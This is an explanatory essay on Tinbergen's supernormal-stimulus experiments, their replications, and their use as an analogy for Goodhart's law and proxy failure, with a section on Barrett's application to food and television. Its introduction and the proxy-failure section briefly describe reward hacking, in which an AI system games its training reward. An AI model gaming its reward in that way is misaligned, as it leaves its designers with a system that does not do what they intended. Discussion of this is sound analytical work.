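# Tinbergen's supernormal stimuli as an analogy for proxy exploitation

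## Tinbergen's experiments with eggs, gull chicks and sticklebacks

A supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, is a stimulus that draws a stronger response from an animal than the natural object for which the response evolved. In the standard examples, a shorebird tries to sit on a giant egg, and a gull chick pecks harder at a painted stick than at a parent's beak. Both come from the work of Niko Tinbergen (1907–1988), a Dutch zoologist at Leiden and later at Oxford, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine with Konrad Lorenz and Karl von Frisch. He showed animals dummies, which were artificial eggs, beaks or fish that he could alter one feature at a time.

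Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed these experiments as an analogy that involves three terms. A proxy is a measurable or detectable feature that stands in for the thing that matters, as an exam mark stands in for learning. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores highly on its training reward in ways its designers did not want. In the analogy, the high-scoring system resembles the bird on the giant egg. Whether that comparison holds depends first on what the birds and fish did, and the record of that is patchier than most retellings suggest.

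### Sign stimuli and how they add up

Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that an animal's unlearned behaviour responds to only a few of the stimuli it senses, which he called sign stimuli. A nestling thrush, for instance, gapes for food at almost any moving object above its eye level, even one three millimetres across. If the same object is held lower, the bird looks at it but does not gape. Something in the nervous system must link the cue to the response, and Tinbergen and Lorenz called it the innate releasing mechanism, a term that describes its function but not how the nerves perform it.

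Tinbergen insisted that each such mechanism belongs to a response, not to an object. A female stickleback follows a red male to his nest by sight. Once inside, she lays her eggs in response to his repeated prodding with his snout, not to the sight of him. When Tinbergen removed the male and prodded her with a glass rod, she laid just as well. On this account, the female has several separate responses, each with its own short list of cues, rather than a general picture of a male that a dummy could match well or badly.

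Usually more than one cue acts on a response, and Tinbergen's rule for combining them is heterogeneous summation: different cues add up, and the strength of the response depends on the total, whichever cues supply it. The male grayling butterfly, which chases passing females, shows how this works. A dark paper butterfly draws more chases than a white one, a fluttering one more than a gliding one, a near one more than a distant one. Tinbergen could improve a white, gliding dummy equally well by painting it dark or by making it flutter. In the symbols of his own diagram, *i* is the animal's internal motivation, *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ are the external cues and *th* is a threshold, and the response appears when

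*i* + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ > *th*.

This rule makes experiments with dummies harder to interpret. If an animal responds when a cue is missing, the cue may still matter, because the other cues together may have exceeded the threshold without it. A very strongly motivated animal will also accept good and bad dummies alike. The rule allows for supernormal stimuli, because a dummy that lacks most of the natural cues could still produce a higher total than the real object if one of its remaining cues were strong enough. But the rule doesn't indicate which cues an experimenter can push past their natural value, or how far.

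Later work did not support every sign stimulus that Tinbergen proposed. In 1937 he and Lorenz pulled a cardboard silhouette on a line above young turkeys. The birds were alarmed when its short end led, making it look like a hawk, and calmer when its long end led, making it look like a goose. Lorenz's student Wolfgang Schleidt repeated the experiment in 1961 and found that the turkeys were responding to the silhouette's speed, not its shape. Burkhardt (2008) notes in *Dilemmas in the Constitution of and Exportation of Ethological Facts* that the hawk-and-goose pictures nonetheless went on to appear on the covers of two textbooks.

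### Eggs

Tinbergen described the giant egg in a short passage on supernormal sign stimuli in his book *The Study of Instinct* (1951). The oystercatcher, a black-and-white shorebird, normally lays about three eggs, but Tinbergen reported that it preferred a clutch of five. He also offered it a choice between an egg of normal size, one the size of a herring gull's egg, and one twice as long as the herring gull's. In most cases it chose the largest. In this passage, Tinbergen didn't give the exact proportion or the number of birds or trials.

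Such informality was normal in the field at the time. Burkhardt recounts a 1949 conversation in which Lorenz said he never attributed a behaviour to a species until he had seen it at least five times. Tinbergen laughed and said Lorenz had often done so after seeing it once, and Lorenz cheerfully agreed. The oystercatcher result may well be right, since later work on gulls is consistent with it, but it is thin evidence for such a widely used image.

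Orange Pill Wiki's *The Egg and the Volleyball*, which presents the experiment as the founding image of the psychologist Deirdre Barrett's extension of the idea to people, also changes the details. Its plaster egg is the size of a volleyball, and the bird abandons its own viable eggs to sit on it. A herring gull's egg is roughly seven centimetres long, so the largest egg in the 1951 test measured about fourteen, while a volleyball is about twenty-one centimetres across. The abandoned eggs matter more for the analogy than the change in size. Tinbergen recorded which egg a bird chose when several lay in front of it, and that choice does not show that the bird would abandon its brood.

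Some often-quoted egg results don't show a preference. New World Encyclopedia's *Nikolaas Tinbergen* describes how greylag geese will roll an oversized egg towards the nest, but will do the same with a golf ball or a doorknob, which suggests the goose is undiscriminating. To show a supernormal effect, the experimenter also has to offer the natural object and find that the animal prefers the exaggerated one.

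The most thorough work was on herring gulls. Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends painted about two hundred dummy eggs, had others made square or gigantic, and took them with his students to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*. He and Rudolf Drent published the full analysis in 1982. In the choice tests, observers placed two dummies on the rim of a gull's nest and noted which one the gull rolled in first. The gulls preferred larger eggs to normal ones. Colour also affected their choice, but less than size did.

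Tinbergen had earlier thought that colour hardly mattered to the species. He wrote in 1948 that blue, yellow, black and white eggs all worked equally well in getting a herring gull to sit, with red as the one exception. Gulls throw red objects out of the nest, for reasons he could not explain. When he gave a gull a wooden egg of normal size and shape but bright red, the bird kept starting to sit down and then stopped to peck at the egg. If it managed to sit, the feel of the egg was enough to make it settle. The two findings on colour can be reconciled, since a broody gull may accept eggs of different colours and still favour one when it has to choose. The red egg also shows that a more vivid dummy does not always work better, because the vividness may trigger a different response that competes with the first.

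### Gull chicks

An adult herring gull has a yellow beak with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. Newly hatched chicks peck at the patch, and the parent regurgitates food. Before Tinbergen, the German ornithologist Friedrich Goethe had shown two chicks a stuffed head with the red patch and another with the patch painted yellow. The chicks pecked 66 times at the first head and 26 times at the second.

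Tinbergen also tested chicks with cardboard heads whose beaks carried patches in various colours and positions. Textbooks cite this experiment as evidence that chicks prefer red, but in the figures he published in Dutch in 1948, a black patch drew more pecks than the red one. Tinbergen later blamed his procedure, because he had shown the red-patched head far more often than the others, and he adjusted the data to allow for this. In later accounts he described an experiment he had never carried out, in which every head appeared equally often.

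Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recounts that ten Cate came across the discrepancies while going through data sheets and dummies that Tinbergen had left at Leiden. Ten Cate began to mention them in his lectures, and some of his students proposed repeating the experiment. In 2009 he published an essay on how Tinbergen's successive versions had drifted from the data, alongside the report of the new experiment. In that report, *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) used replicas of the original cardboard heads. When they showed the red patch more often than the rest, as in the 1940s, red again did not come first, and the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately fast. When they showed all the heads equally often, red came first and the other heads kept their order. Tinbergen had therefore guessed correctly what was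 wrong with his experiment, and his corrected figures were fairly close to the results he would have obtained by showing all the heads equally often.

The replication settles the colour of the patch but does not bear on supernormality, since real parents have a red patch. The evidence for supernormality comes from a 1950 paper by Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck, who showed chicks a long series of altered heads. Some, such as those with a long narrow beak, did better than a normal head. The strongest stimulus was a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed end, not a beak with an enlarged spot. Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical test on the difference.

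Ross-Smith (2009) compared the banded rod with a flat card head in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, a doctoral thesis at Cardiff. She studied a close relative of the herring gull, with the same red spot on its bill, on the island of Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel. Her main experiment used 31 chicks that had hatched in an incubator and had never seen a parent. In 30 seconds they pecked the rod 21.7 times on average and the card head 17.1 times. The rod had a real advantage of about a quarter, but the chicks still pecked the head often.

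The same experiment tested Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation. They had suggested that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's beak from below, where the beak looks narrow and the spot like a long red streak, so the rod exaggerates a view the chick expects. Ross-Smith made a card head showing the view from below, and it drew 16.2 pecks, no more than the head in profile. The chicks' preference for the rod also grew with age, although the explanation was meant to cover only the first feed. Chicks of several gull species whose parents have no red spot also prefer such rods.

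At least for thickness, the chicks' response peaked at an intermediate value. Ross-Smith presented rods of seven diameters to 54 chicks from the colony. Pecking rose from 13.3 at 1 mm to about 18.6 at 3 to 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm.

To find out which features of the rod chicks responded to, she used a new group of 22 incubator-hatched chicks and added the features to the card head one at a time.

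| Dummy | Mean pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary card head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin beak | 10.5 |
| Head with a long beak | 11.1 |
| Head with a red beak and yellow spot | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes across the spot | 17.1 |
| Banded red rod | 20.9 |

The stripes mattered most, then the red, while length and thinness added almost nothing. The results closely fit Tinbergen's summation rule. The four separate gains over the ordinary head add up to about 10.9 pecks, and the rod, which has all four features, gained 10.5. No gull has white stripes on a red beak, so the most effective part of the stimulus does not exaggerate anything on the parent's head.

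The rod's advantage over the ordinary head is less stable than it looks in the table. In a companion series with another 22 chicks, Ross-Smith instead gave the heads three of the rod's four features at a time. Leaving out the stripes reduced pecking the most, which agrees with the first series. But the ordinary head now drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. She attributes this to five of the six dummies in this series being so attractive that they raised the chicks' pecking at everything, including the plain head. If so, the rod's advantage depends partly on what else a chick has seen in the same session.

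Ross-Smith suggests that the stripes attract chicks because they treat the rod as food and not as a parent. In the first week after hatching, gulls of several species switch to bringing their young soft prey such as worms and small fish. Regurgitated meals on Flat Holm often contained ragworms, which are long, thin, reddish and segmented. In Ross-Smith's feeding tests, chicks tended to choose items that shared the rod's stripes, redness or thinness. A 1981 observation of ring-billed gulls by Michael Conover and D. E. Miller also fits this explanation. The chicks gave peeping calls to dummies that resembled a real head, but stayed fairly quiet in front of rods while pecking at them vigorously.

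The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. Worms have many segments, yet Ross-Smith's chicks showed no consistent preference for a rod striped along its whole length over one with three stripes. She argues that prey arrives in a tangled mass, so a few visible stripes have to be enough. She also grants that her experiments could not rule out that the preference is an accidental by-product of how the chick's nervous system works. If the food explanation is right, however, this famous example of a supernormal stimulus needs a new description. The chick would be pecking at a fair imitation of a worm, rather than mistaking an exaggerated beak for a better parent. Its preference for the rod over the beak would then mean that one natural target of pecking, the worm, had outdone another, the parent's beak.

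### Sticklebacks

In spring the male three-spined stickleback turns red on the throat and belly, takes over a territory and drives out other males. Tinbergen and his co-workers made two sets of dummies, each with some dead sticklebacks and some cruder shapes. One set was red underneath, and the other had the silver and dark green of a female or of a male out of season. They put the dummies into more than twenty occupied territories, one at a time and for a fixed period, and the red ones provoked much fiercer attacks. When they replaced a territory's owner with a dummy, a red one held back the neighbouring male for a while, but one without red hardly did. Females followed only the red dummies.

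Shape made very little difference, but a dummy with a red back worked much less well than one with a red belly. A male that had grown up without ever seeing another stickleback reacted in the same way. Tinbergen's 1948 summary gives no counts of bites, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In the 1948 experiments, male sticklebacks responded more to crude dummies with a red belly than to realistic ones without it, which makes the red belly a sign stimulus. A supernormal effect would require a dummy to provoke fiercer attacks than a live red male. Retellings often claim this, but the experiments do not show it. Tinbergen wrote that anyone who finds the more effective of two dummies should then test it against the live animal, since any remaining gap means that the dummy still lacks some cue. His courtship tests do not show a supernormal effect either. Males courted a rough dummy with a swollen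 belly and took little notice of a dead fish with a flat one. They also courted live males that he had overfed until they bulged.

The effect of red on attacks has proved hard to repeat. When the American ethologist William Rowland re-examined it in 1982, his territorial males tended to bite the non-red dummy more than the red one. Rowland and Piet Sevenster returned to the classic dummy experiments in 1985, and again red did not produce the straightforward increase in attacks that textbooks describe. Tinbergen's own account suggests one possible reason, since in it red provokes a male on his own territory and frightens him elsewhere. A male who is both angry and intimidated may well bite less, so a count of bites would miss part of red's effect. If so, the red belly would still be a signal, though it would not simply trigger attacks.

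Better evidence for a supernormal effect in sticklebacks comes from a 1989 study of body size, in which Rowland gave females ready to spawn a choice between two moving dummy males of different sizes. The females favoured the larger dummy, even when it was bigger than a normal male.

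## Why animals prefer exaggerated signals, and how this compares with Goodhart's law

Baerends's gulls and Rowland's female sticklebacks both preferred something larger than normal. If such a preference wastes an animal's effort, natural selection should have removed it, so its persistence needs explaining. Some biologists treat it as an accident, others as a side effect of something useful or even as a sensible policy. Endler and Basolo (1998) pointed out that researchers have given different names to overlapping ideas.

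### Where the preference might come from

Natural selection may never have acted against a preference for exaggerated signals, because a gull that never meets a giant egg loses nothing by being strongly attracted to one. In 1993, Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist called such untested tendencies hidden preferences.

In *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) simulated how preferences for exaggerated signals arise and how others come to exploit them. In their game, a female bird decides how much effort, *x*, to put into breeding when a male is present. The male gains *x*, while she gains *x* − *x*², so she does best at *x* = 0.5, but he gains more the more effort she makes. Male appearance could mutate, as could the female's separate response to each appearance.

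When only one appearance was possible, the females' effort stayed near 0.5. When two or more were possible, their effort never settled and was usually too high. This is because a female's response to an appearance that no male has doesn't affect her success, so mutations change that response at random. Eventually a male is born with an appearance that happens to draw too much effort, and his descendants spread. Selection then weakens the females' response to that appearance, but by then their responses to other appearances have drifted.

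Random drift explains why animals might have odd preferences, but not why they so often prefer the larger, brighter or louder object. If every response drifted independently, gulls would be as likely to overvalue tiny eggs as giant ones. But Enquist and colleagues point out that even 1,000 on-off receptors would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, and no real brain could store a separate response to each. Animals have to generalise from familiar things to similar new ones, so their responses don't drift independently. When the researchers gave the females a small artificial neural network, which generalises in this way, males still exploited them, though somewhat less.

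When an animal generalises but also has to tell good objects from bad ones, it can err in a consistent direction. Psychologists call the learned version of this error peak shift. After an animal learns to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one, it responds most to a stimulus that differs from the unrewarded one even more than the rewarded one does. In H. M. Hanson's 1959 experiment, pigeons got food for pecking at a key lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, but not at 560. When Hanson then showed them a range of colours, they pecked most at about 540.

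Ghirlanda and Enquist argued in 2003 that supernormal preferences are essentially the same phenomenon as peak shift, with evolution in place of training. A bird's ancestors left more young when they sat on good eggs than when they sat on poor ones, which would push the response away from the poor ones. Ross-Smith notes that the comparison is limited because peak shift can only exaggerate an existing trait, whereas some supernormal preferences are for new traits, such as the white stripes on the rod shown to gull chicks.

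The psychologist John Staddon suggested in 1975 that the bias could arise if mistakes in one direction do more harm overall than mistakes in the other. If undersized eggs are common and usually fail, while oversized ones hardly ever occur, a bird that prefers large eggs avoids a frequent mistake and risks only a rare one. This preference would work well in the nests the bird normally encounters, and its flaw would appear only when an experimenter introduced an oversized plaster egg.

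A bias towards exaggerated signals is hard to tell from sound judgement. In *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, Bose, Windorfer and colleagues (2020) studied a small cichlid fish from Lake Tanganyika that lives in empty snail shells. They gave each fish 20 hours to choose among seven 3D-printed shells, whose sizes ran from three standard deviations below the natural average to three above it. The fish's favourite size averaged 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. This may have been a good choice rather than a bias, because shells that large are rare but not impossible, and a longer shell may let a fish retreat further from a predator.

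Other preferences may have evolved for a different purpose. Females of several fish species prefer red mates, even in species whose males are not red. Ross-Smith cites research that traces this to food containing carotenoids, the red and orange pigments that animals need but cannot make. She similarly suggests that gull chicks peck at a banded rod because it resembles a worm. To test this, she proposes comparing many gull species. If all their chicks responded to the rod in the same way, the response would look more like an accident of the gull nervous system, while differences between species would point to selection.

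### A worked example

An invented bird makes the peak-shift explanation concrete. Suppose that its natural eggs range in size from 8 to 10, and that its response to an egg of size *x* is

*R*(*x*) = exp(−(*x* − 10)²/8) − 0.5 · exp(−(*x* − 8)²/8).

The first term is an attraction that peaks at the best natural size, 10. The second is an aversion, half as strong, that peaks at the poorest natural size, 8. Suppose that an egg's true value, its chance of producing a healthy chick, equals the first term alone, so it is highest at 10 and falls equally on both sides. The last column of the table gives a simpler rule for comparison, in which the response is *x*/10.

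| Egg size | True value | Response *R* | Response that rises with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 10.6 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.60 |

Both rules rank the natural eggs correctly, so watching the bird choose among them would not reveal which rule it follows. The rules diverge above size 10. At that size the attraction has levelled off but the aversion is still fading, so *R* keeps rising to a peak of about 0.74 near 10.6. Any egg between 10 and roughly 11.2 draws a stronger response than the best natural egg. An egg of size 12 is worth no more than one of size 8, but it draws a response about five times as strong.

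A bird following *R* prefers an egg of size 10.6 and loses only 4 per cent of the possible value by choosing it. A bird whose response keeps rising with size takes the largest egg on offer, and loses almost all of that value if the egg is size 16.

Animals may differ in which kind of rule they have. Ross-Smith's chicks pecked most at rods of intermediate thickness, which fits a peaked response. The cichlids' preference rose almost to the end of the range that Bose and colleagues tested, so it might have no limit or might peak further out. The invented curve is harder to fit to Tinbergen's oystercatcher, which usually chose an egg more than twice as long as its own. *R* would be practically zero for an egg of that size, so a shift as slight as the one in the example cannot explain the choice. It would take a much broader curve or a response that keeps rising.

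### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In the example, the bird's response is the proxy and a healthy chick is the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising for a proxy can break its statistical link with the goal.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the item that scores highest on the proxy probably has both a high goal value and a positive error. If the goal and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an item four points above average on the proxy will, on average, be only two points above average on the goal. Choosing by the proxy still helps, but the gain on the goal is smaller than the gain on the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

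Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes the proxy to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. That relationship may have been only an approximation that worked in the familiar range, like a straight line fitted to part of a curve. The relationship itself may also change. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design speed.

In causal failure, someone changes the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. For example, a teacher who changes the marks on an exam does not teach the students anything. Similarly, a poultry keeper who padded small eggs with plaster might make a hen sit more eagerly without improving the eggs.

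Adversarial failure requires another party with its own goals. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the chooser's proxy equals its goal plus an irrelevant quantity *X*, and the other party favours cases in which *X* and its own goal are both high. When the chooser then selects for a high proxy, it also selects for high *X*, which serves the other party's goal.

The giant egg fits both forms of the extremal variant. The bird's rule works for natural eggs but fails outside their range, as in the worked example. The relationship between size and offspring also changes, since Tinbergen's largest egg was a dummy with no chick inside. The egg does not fit the adversarial variant, because although Tinbergen had his own goals, he did not profit from the bird's loss, and a bird's preference for plaster eggs does not make them multiply. The adversarial variant fits brood parasites such as the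 cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and predators that lure their prey, because both multiply when their victims respond to the signal.

The adversarial and extremal variants can occur together, since in Manheim and Garrabrant's account an adversary can work by pushing a proxy to extremes. An adversary can also succeed without exaggeration, by faithfully imitating something the victim normally responds to. The evidence from lures and cuckoos does not always show whether the signal is exaggerated or just a faithful imitation.

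### Jellyfish lures and cuckoo calls

Haddock and Dunn (2015), in *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, tested whether the jellyfish *Olindias formosus* lures fish with its tentacle tips, which glow green under blue light. They put juvenile rockfish on one side of a clear barrier and placed a jellyfish, a jellyfish-shaped decoy without tentacles or nothing on the other. They ran seventeen 15-minute trials for each combination of these three setups with blue, yellow or white light. Under blue light, the fish attacked the barrier nearly seven times as often when the jellyfish was behind it as in either control. Under yellow or white light, when the glow was absent or hard to see, they attacked no more often with the jellyfish there than in the controls.

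The experiment is good evidence that the glow attracts prey, and the adversarial reading fits if this helps the jellyfish catch more fish. That it does is an inference, because the barrier prevented any captures. Haddock and Dunn also call the glow a supernormal stimulus, but they did not compare it with the natural food that the fish mistake it for. They suggest that fish may be looking for glowing algae, or for prey with algae in its gut. If the tentacle tips simply resemble such food, the glow is mimicry rather than a supernormal stimulus.

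The two researchers also shone a green laser pointer onto coral reefs. By day, wrasses and goatfish chased the spot for minutes and bit at it. At night, when the beam stood out far more, fish fled from it and some leapt out of the water. The more vivid stimulus did not work better, as with Tinbergen's red egg.

Cuckoos are the textbook example of an adversary that exploits another animal's response to a signal. A common cuckoo chick throws the host's young out of the nest, and the hosts then feed it alone. Earlier experiments found that its begging calls stimulate reed warblers as much as the calls of a whole brood, and that they also make red-winged blackbirds feed more.

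Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, expected the same of barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom parasitise. In a nature reserve in north-eastern China, they fastened a speaker within 30 centimetres of swallow nests and counted feeding visits over an hour. The speaker was either silent or played the calls of swallow chicks, of cuckoo chicks raised by reed warblers, or of a cuckoo raised by swallows. Males fed their chicks less during both kinds of cuckoo call than in silence, while females fed less only during the calls of the warbler-raised cuckoos.

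The cuckoo calls were several decibels quieter than the swallow calls, which might explain why they were less effective, but not why they were worse than silence. All the calls of swallow-raised cuckoos came from a single chick, recorded on a phone. The silent hour always came first, although the statistical analysis considered playback order. Even the swallow chicks' own calls did not consistently change feeding compared with silence, so it is unclear whether any begging call played near these nests could have increased it.

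Tian and colleagues conclude that cuckoos have adapted their calls to their usual hosts and that the calls do not work on every species. That would fit the adversarial variant, in which a cheat succeeds by matching a particular victim's proxy. But adaptation to usual hosts cannot be the whole explanation, because common cuckoo calls also worked on red-winged blackbirds, an American species that common cuckoos do not parasitise. The reed warbler result raises the same doubt about exaggeration as the jellyfish does, because the sound of a whole brood is normal for a host to hear and is abnormal here only in coming from one chick.

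### One mechanism or several

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue instead that a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure, underlies cases in biology, economics and machine learning. They propose that whenever selection or reward depends on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal, though the failure is often only partial.

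Oliver Braganza, one of the four authors, gave examples in the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock’s feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). When the French colonial government in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, people soon began releasing tailless rats to breed, and some set up rat farms. Peahens preferred males with larger tails, perhaps at first because the tail indicated fitness, and tails grew until their burden outweighed their advantage in mating. In AI, the function that a system optimises is a proxy for what people want from it. Braganza stressed that the peacock does not intend to cheat, and that competition can limit the damage, since a firm whose internal targets lead it to make unusable products will go out of business.

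The giant egg doesn't fit this mechanism well. The bird's response was already flawed, and Tinbergen exposed the flaw by offering an egg outside the natural size range. Among natural eggs, size remained as good a guide to a healthy chick as it had been before his experiment. In Hanoi, by contrast, the bounty itself made a tail less reliable evidence of a dead rat.

Another difficulty is that the goal can change, as it can with peacocks. If most peahens prefer long tails, a peahen who chooses a long-tailed mate will tend to have sons that other peahens choose. The tail then becomes part of what makes a mate valuable, even if it no longer indicates health. The rat tails collected in Hanoi did not become valuable to the officials in this way.

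John and colleagues can answer that they claim only a tendency, and that they examine differences between fields as well as similarities. On that reading, their account covers cases where whatever exploits the proxy becomes more common as a result. This includes cuckoos and AI systems whose training reinforces whatever a reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings) scores highly, but excludes a lone dummy egg.

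Biologists have observed this pressure directly. In a 1996 experiment described by Enquist and colleagues, William Rice let male fruit flies evolve while preventing the females from evolving in response. After 30 to 40 generations, the males were better at mating with females that had already mated, and the females exposed to them died at a higher rate. In dance flies, the proxy itself has become less informative. Males bring females prey in exchange for mating, and prefer females with large abdomens. In one species, a large abdomen reliably shows that a female's eggs are developing. But females of a related species, the long-tailed dance fly, can inflate their abdomens, so a male that chooses by size may give his prey to a female whose eggs are far from ready.

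## Barrett's extension to people and the evidence for it

Long-tailed dance flies exploit a preference found in their own species, and people may do the same to one another with manufactured goods. Deirdre Barrett, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, made this case in her 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli: How Primal Urges Overran Their Evolutionary Purpose*. In her summary of the book, she argues that human instincts for food, sex and territory evolved for life on the savannah 10,000 years ago, and that evolution has been too slow to adapt them to cities and factories.

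Each instinct has what Barrett calls a normal stimulus, the thing it evolved to respond to. Her examples in The World's *Why evolution isn't always good for us* (2013) are an adult partner for the sexual instinct and one's own children for the nurturing instinct. A product can exaggerate a few traits of the normal stimulus, as pornography does with bodies and a big-eyed electronic pet does with infants' features. People then respond to the exaggerated traits and neglect what the instinct was for.

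Barrett points out that animals mostly encounter supernormal stimuli when an experimenter builds them, but people build their own. This affects which kind of proxy failure is involved, because a company that sells more when customers respond more strongly is exploiting the response, as a cuckoo does, rather than studying it, as Tinbergen did. In a reader's review, *Deidre Barrett—Supernormal Stimuli*, Batchelder (2011) complains that Barrett's book has too little about this commercial side.

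### Food and television

Barrett's food example comes from her earlier book, *Waistland*. Fat, salt and sugar were scarce and necessary for foragers, so a strong appetite for them did little harm. According to Harvard Gazette's *Getting to obesity's bottom line* (2007), she holds that manufacturers and advertisers now exaggerate the same qualities, and that this lies at the root of the obesity crisis. Her evidence is the contrast between what foragers could find and what shops sell, together with the spread of obesity. This evidence makes her account of the appetite's origin plausible, but it cannot show that exaggerated taste caused the weight gain, because food also became cheaper and easier to get.

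Sugar also differs from a plaster egg in that a sweet drink does contain the energy its taste signals. Extra energy no longer has the same value to someone who already has enough, which makes this an extremal failure. An artificially sweetened drink, which has the taste without the energy, would be a closer match to the plaster egg, but Barrett does not blame such drinks for obesity.

Barrett's evidence about television is physiological. A sudden sight or sound triggers what Ivan Pavlov called the orienting response, in which a person turns towards the source and freezes, the heart slows, and blood vessels widen in the brain and narrow in the muscles. In the passage that Batchelder quotes, the effect lasts four to six seconds after each stimulus. Rapid cuts between shots trigger the response repeatedly. On this account, viewers eventually stop being alert and their metabolism drops below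 that of someone lying in bed.

A reflex that lasts a few seconds can explain why a cut catches the eye, but it doesn't explain well why people watch all evening. If they are still watching but no longer alert, the cue has lost much of its force.

Barrett's other explanation is social, that a sitcom's laugh track stands in for friends dropping by. University at Buffalo's *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009) describes four studies in which favourite programmes gave people feelings of belonging, even after friends or family had rejected them. This supports her claim that people respond to television as if it were company. It does not show whether this harms them, since a programme that comforts a lonely person may not be taking the place of any friends.

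The evidence closest to Tinbergen's method concerns teddy bears, which had long snouts and low foreheads in the early 1900s and have since become more babyish. Rorotoko's *Supernormal Stimuli* (2010), a feature in Barrett's own words, describes an experiment in which children chose between bears with adult features and bears with infant ones. Four-year-olds chose the adult-looking bear almost two and a half times as often, while children aged six to eight chose the babyish one three times as often. Barrett's explanation is that small children need adults to look after them, while older children are already playing at being parents. The experiment tested a specific cue by giving children a choice, but both options were toys, so it does not show that a toy can attract children more than a real baby does.

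### Reviewers, and the problem of labelling after the fact

In *Curb Your Darwinism*, the historian Marshall Poe accepted Barrett's main point, that some human instincts fit modern life badly, but objected that she presents hypotheses as findings. Nobody has observed the savannah that supposedly shaped human tastes, whereas biologists can watch bacteria evolve resistance in a hospital full of antibiotics. In many cases, nobody has found the wiring behind a supposedly hard-wired instinct either. Poe also thought that calling compulsive gaming and overweight children "crises" was an exaggeration.

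Other reviews were also mixed. *Supernormal Stimuli*, a review on game designer Chris Crawford's website Erasmatazz, supports the book's overall theme and gives eating as the most obvious example, but calls the pages on television an embarrassing rant. The Wall Street Journal's reviewer called the book timely but faulted Barrett for not weighing the drawbacks of these products against their benefits.

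A more basic weakness is that if a product counts as supernormal because it sells, the label cannot explain why it sells. Barrett's examples range from chips and pornography to war propaganda and intellectual pursuits, and she could probably add almost anything popular. Some of her animal cases are just as loose because they involve no exaggerated stimulus. In an article for The Scientist, also called *Supernormal Stimuli*, she describes a fighting fish that attacks its own reflection and a hen that keeps laying although a farmer takes every egg.

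The idea can be tested if someone names the cue, its natural range and the expected harm before looking at what sells. Bose and colleagues knew how shell sizes vary in the lake, so they could say that their cichlids favoured unusually large shells. The idea is harder to test for sweetness. Honey is about four-fifths sugar, so foragers sometimes tasted something far more sugary than a soft drink. Syrup is also sweeter than cola, but few people drink it by the glass. A defender could reply that the cue is sugar combined with acid and bubbles, but they would then be choosing the cue to fit the sales figures.

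Barrett writes that people report similar life satisfaction whether or not they watch television or eat junk food, and that only chronic pain or persistent ill health makes a difference. On her account, then, the case against a product depends mainly on showing that it damages health. Researchers have run relevant trials on food.

### What the diet trials measured

The trials concern ultra-processed foods, which are made industrially from extracted ingredients and additives. Examples include soft drinks, sweets and mass-produced bread. Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues (2019), in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*, cite earlier suggestions that manufacturers engineer such foods to have "supernormal appetitive properties", which is close to Barrett's claim.

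Twenty adults lived on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health for 28 days. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. They ate 508 more kilocalories a day on the ultra-processed diet (standard error 106). They gained 0.9 kg on that diet and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one.

The effect is large, but it doesn't fit Barrett's explanation neatly. Hall and colleagues designed the meals so that both diets offered about the same amounts of sugar, fat and sodium, the cues she names. Participants also rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. The table shows other features that did differ. The eating rates come from *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* (Forde, Mars and de Graaf, 2020), a reanalysis of possible causes.

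| Feature | Ultra-processed diet | Unprocessed diet |
|---|---|---|
| Kilocalories offered per day, with snacks | 5,435 | 5,436 |
| Kilocalories per gram in meals, without drinks | 1.96 | 1.06 |
| Share of energy from protein, with snacks | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Added sugar as a share of all sugar in meals | about 54% | about 1% |
| Grams eaten per minute | 37 | 30 |

Any of these differences might account for part of the 508 kilocalories. Hall and colleagues calculated that protein could explain at most about half, if people kept eating until they had their usual amount of protein. The trial also lacked the comparison that defines a supernormal stimulus, because it measured how much participants ate of the food they were served and never had them choose between the two kinds.

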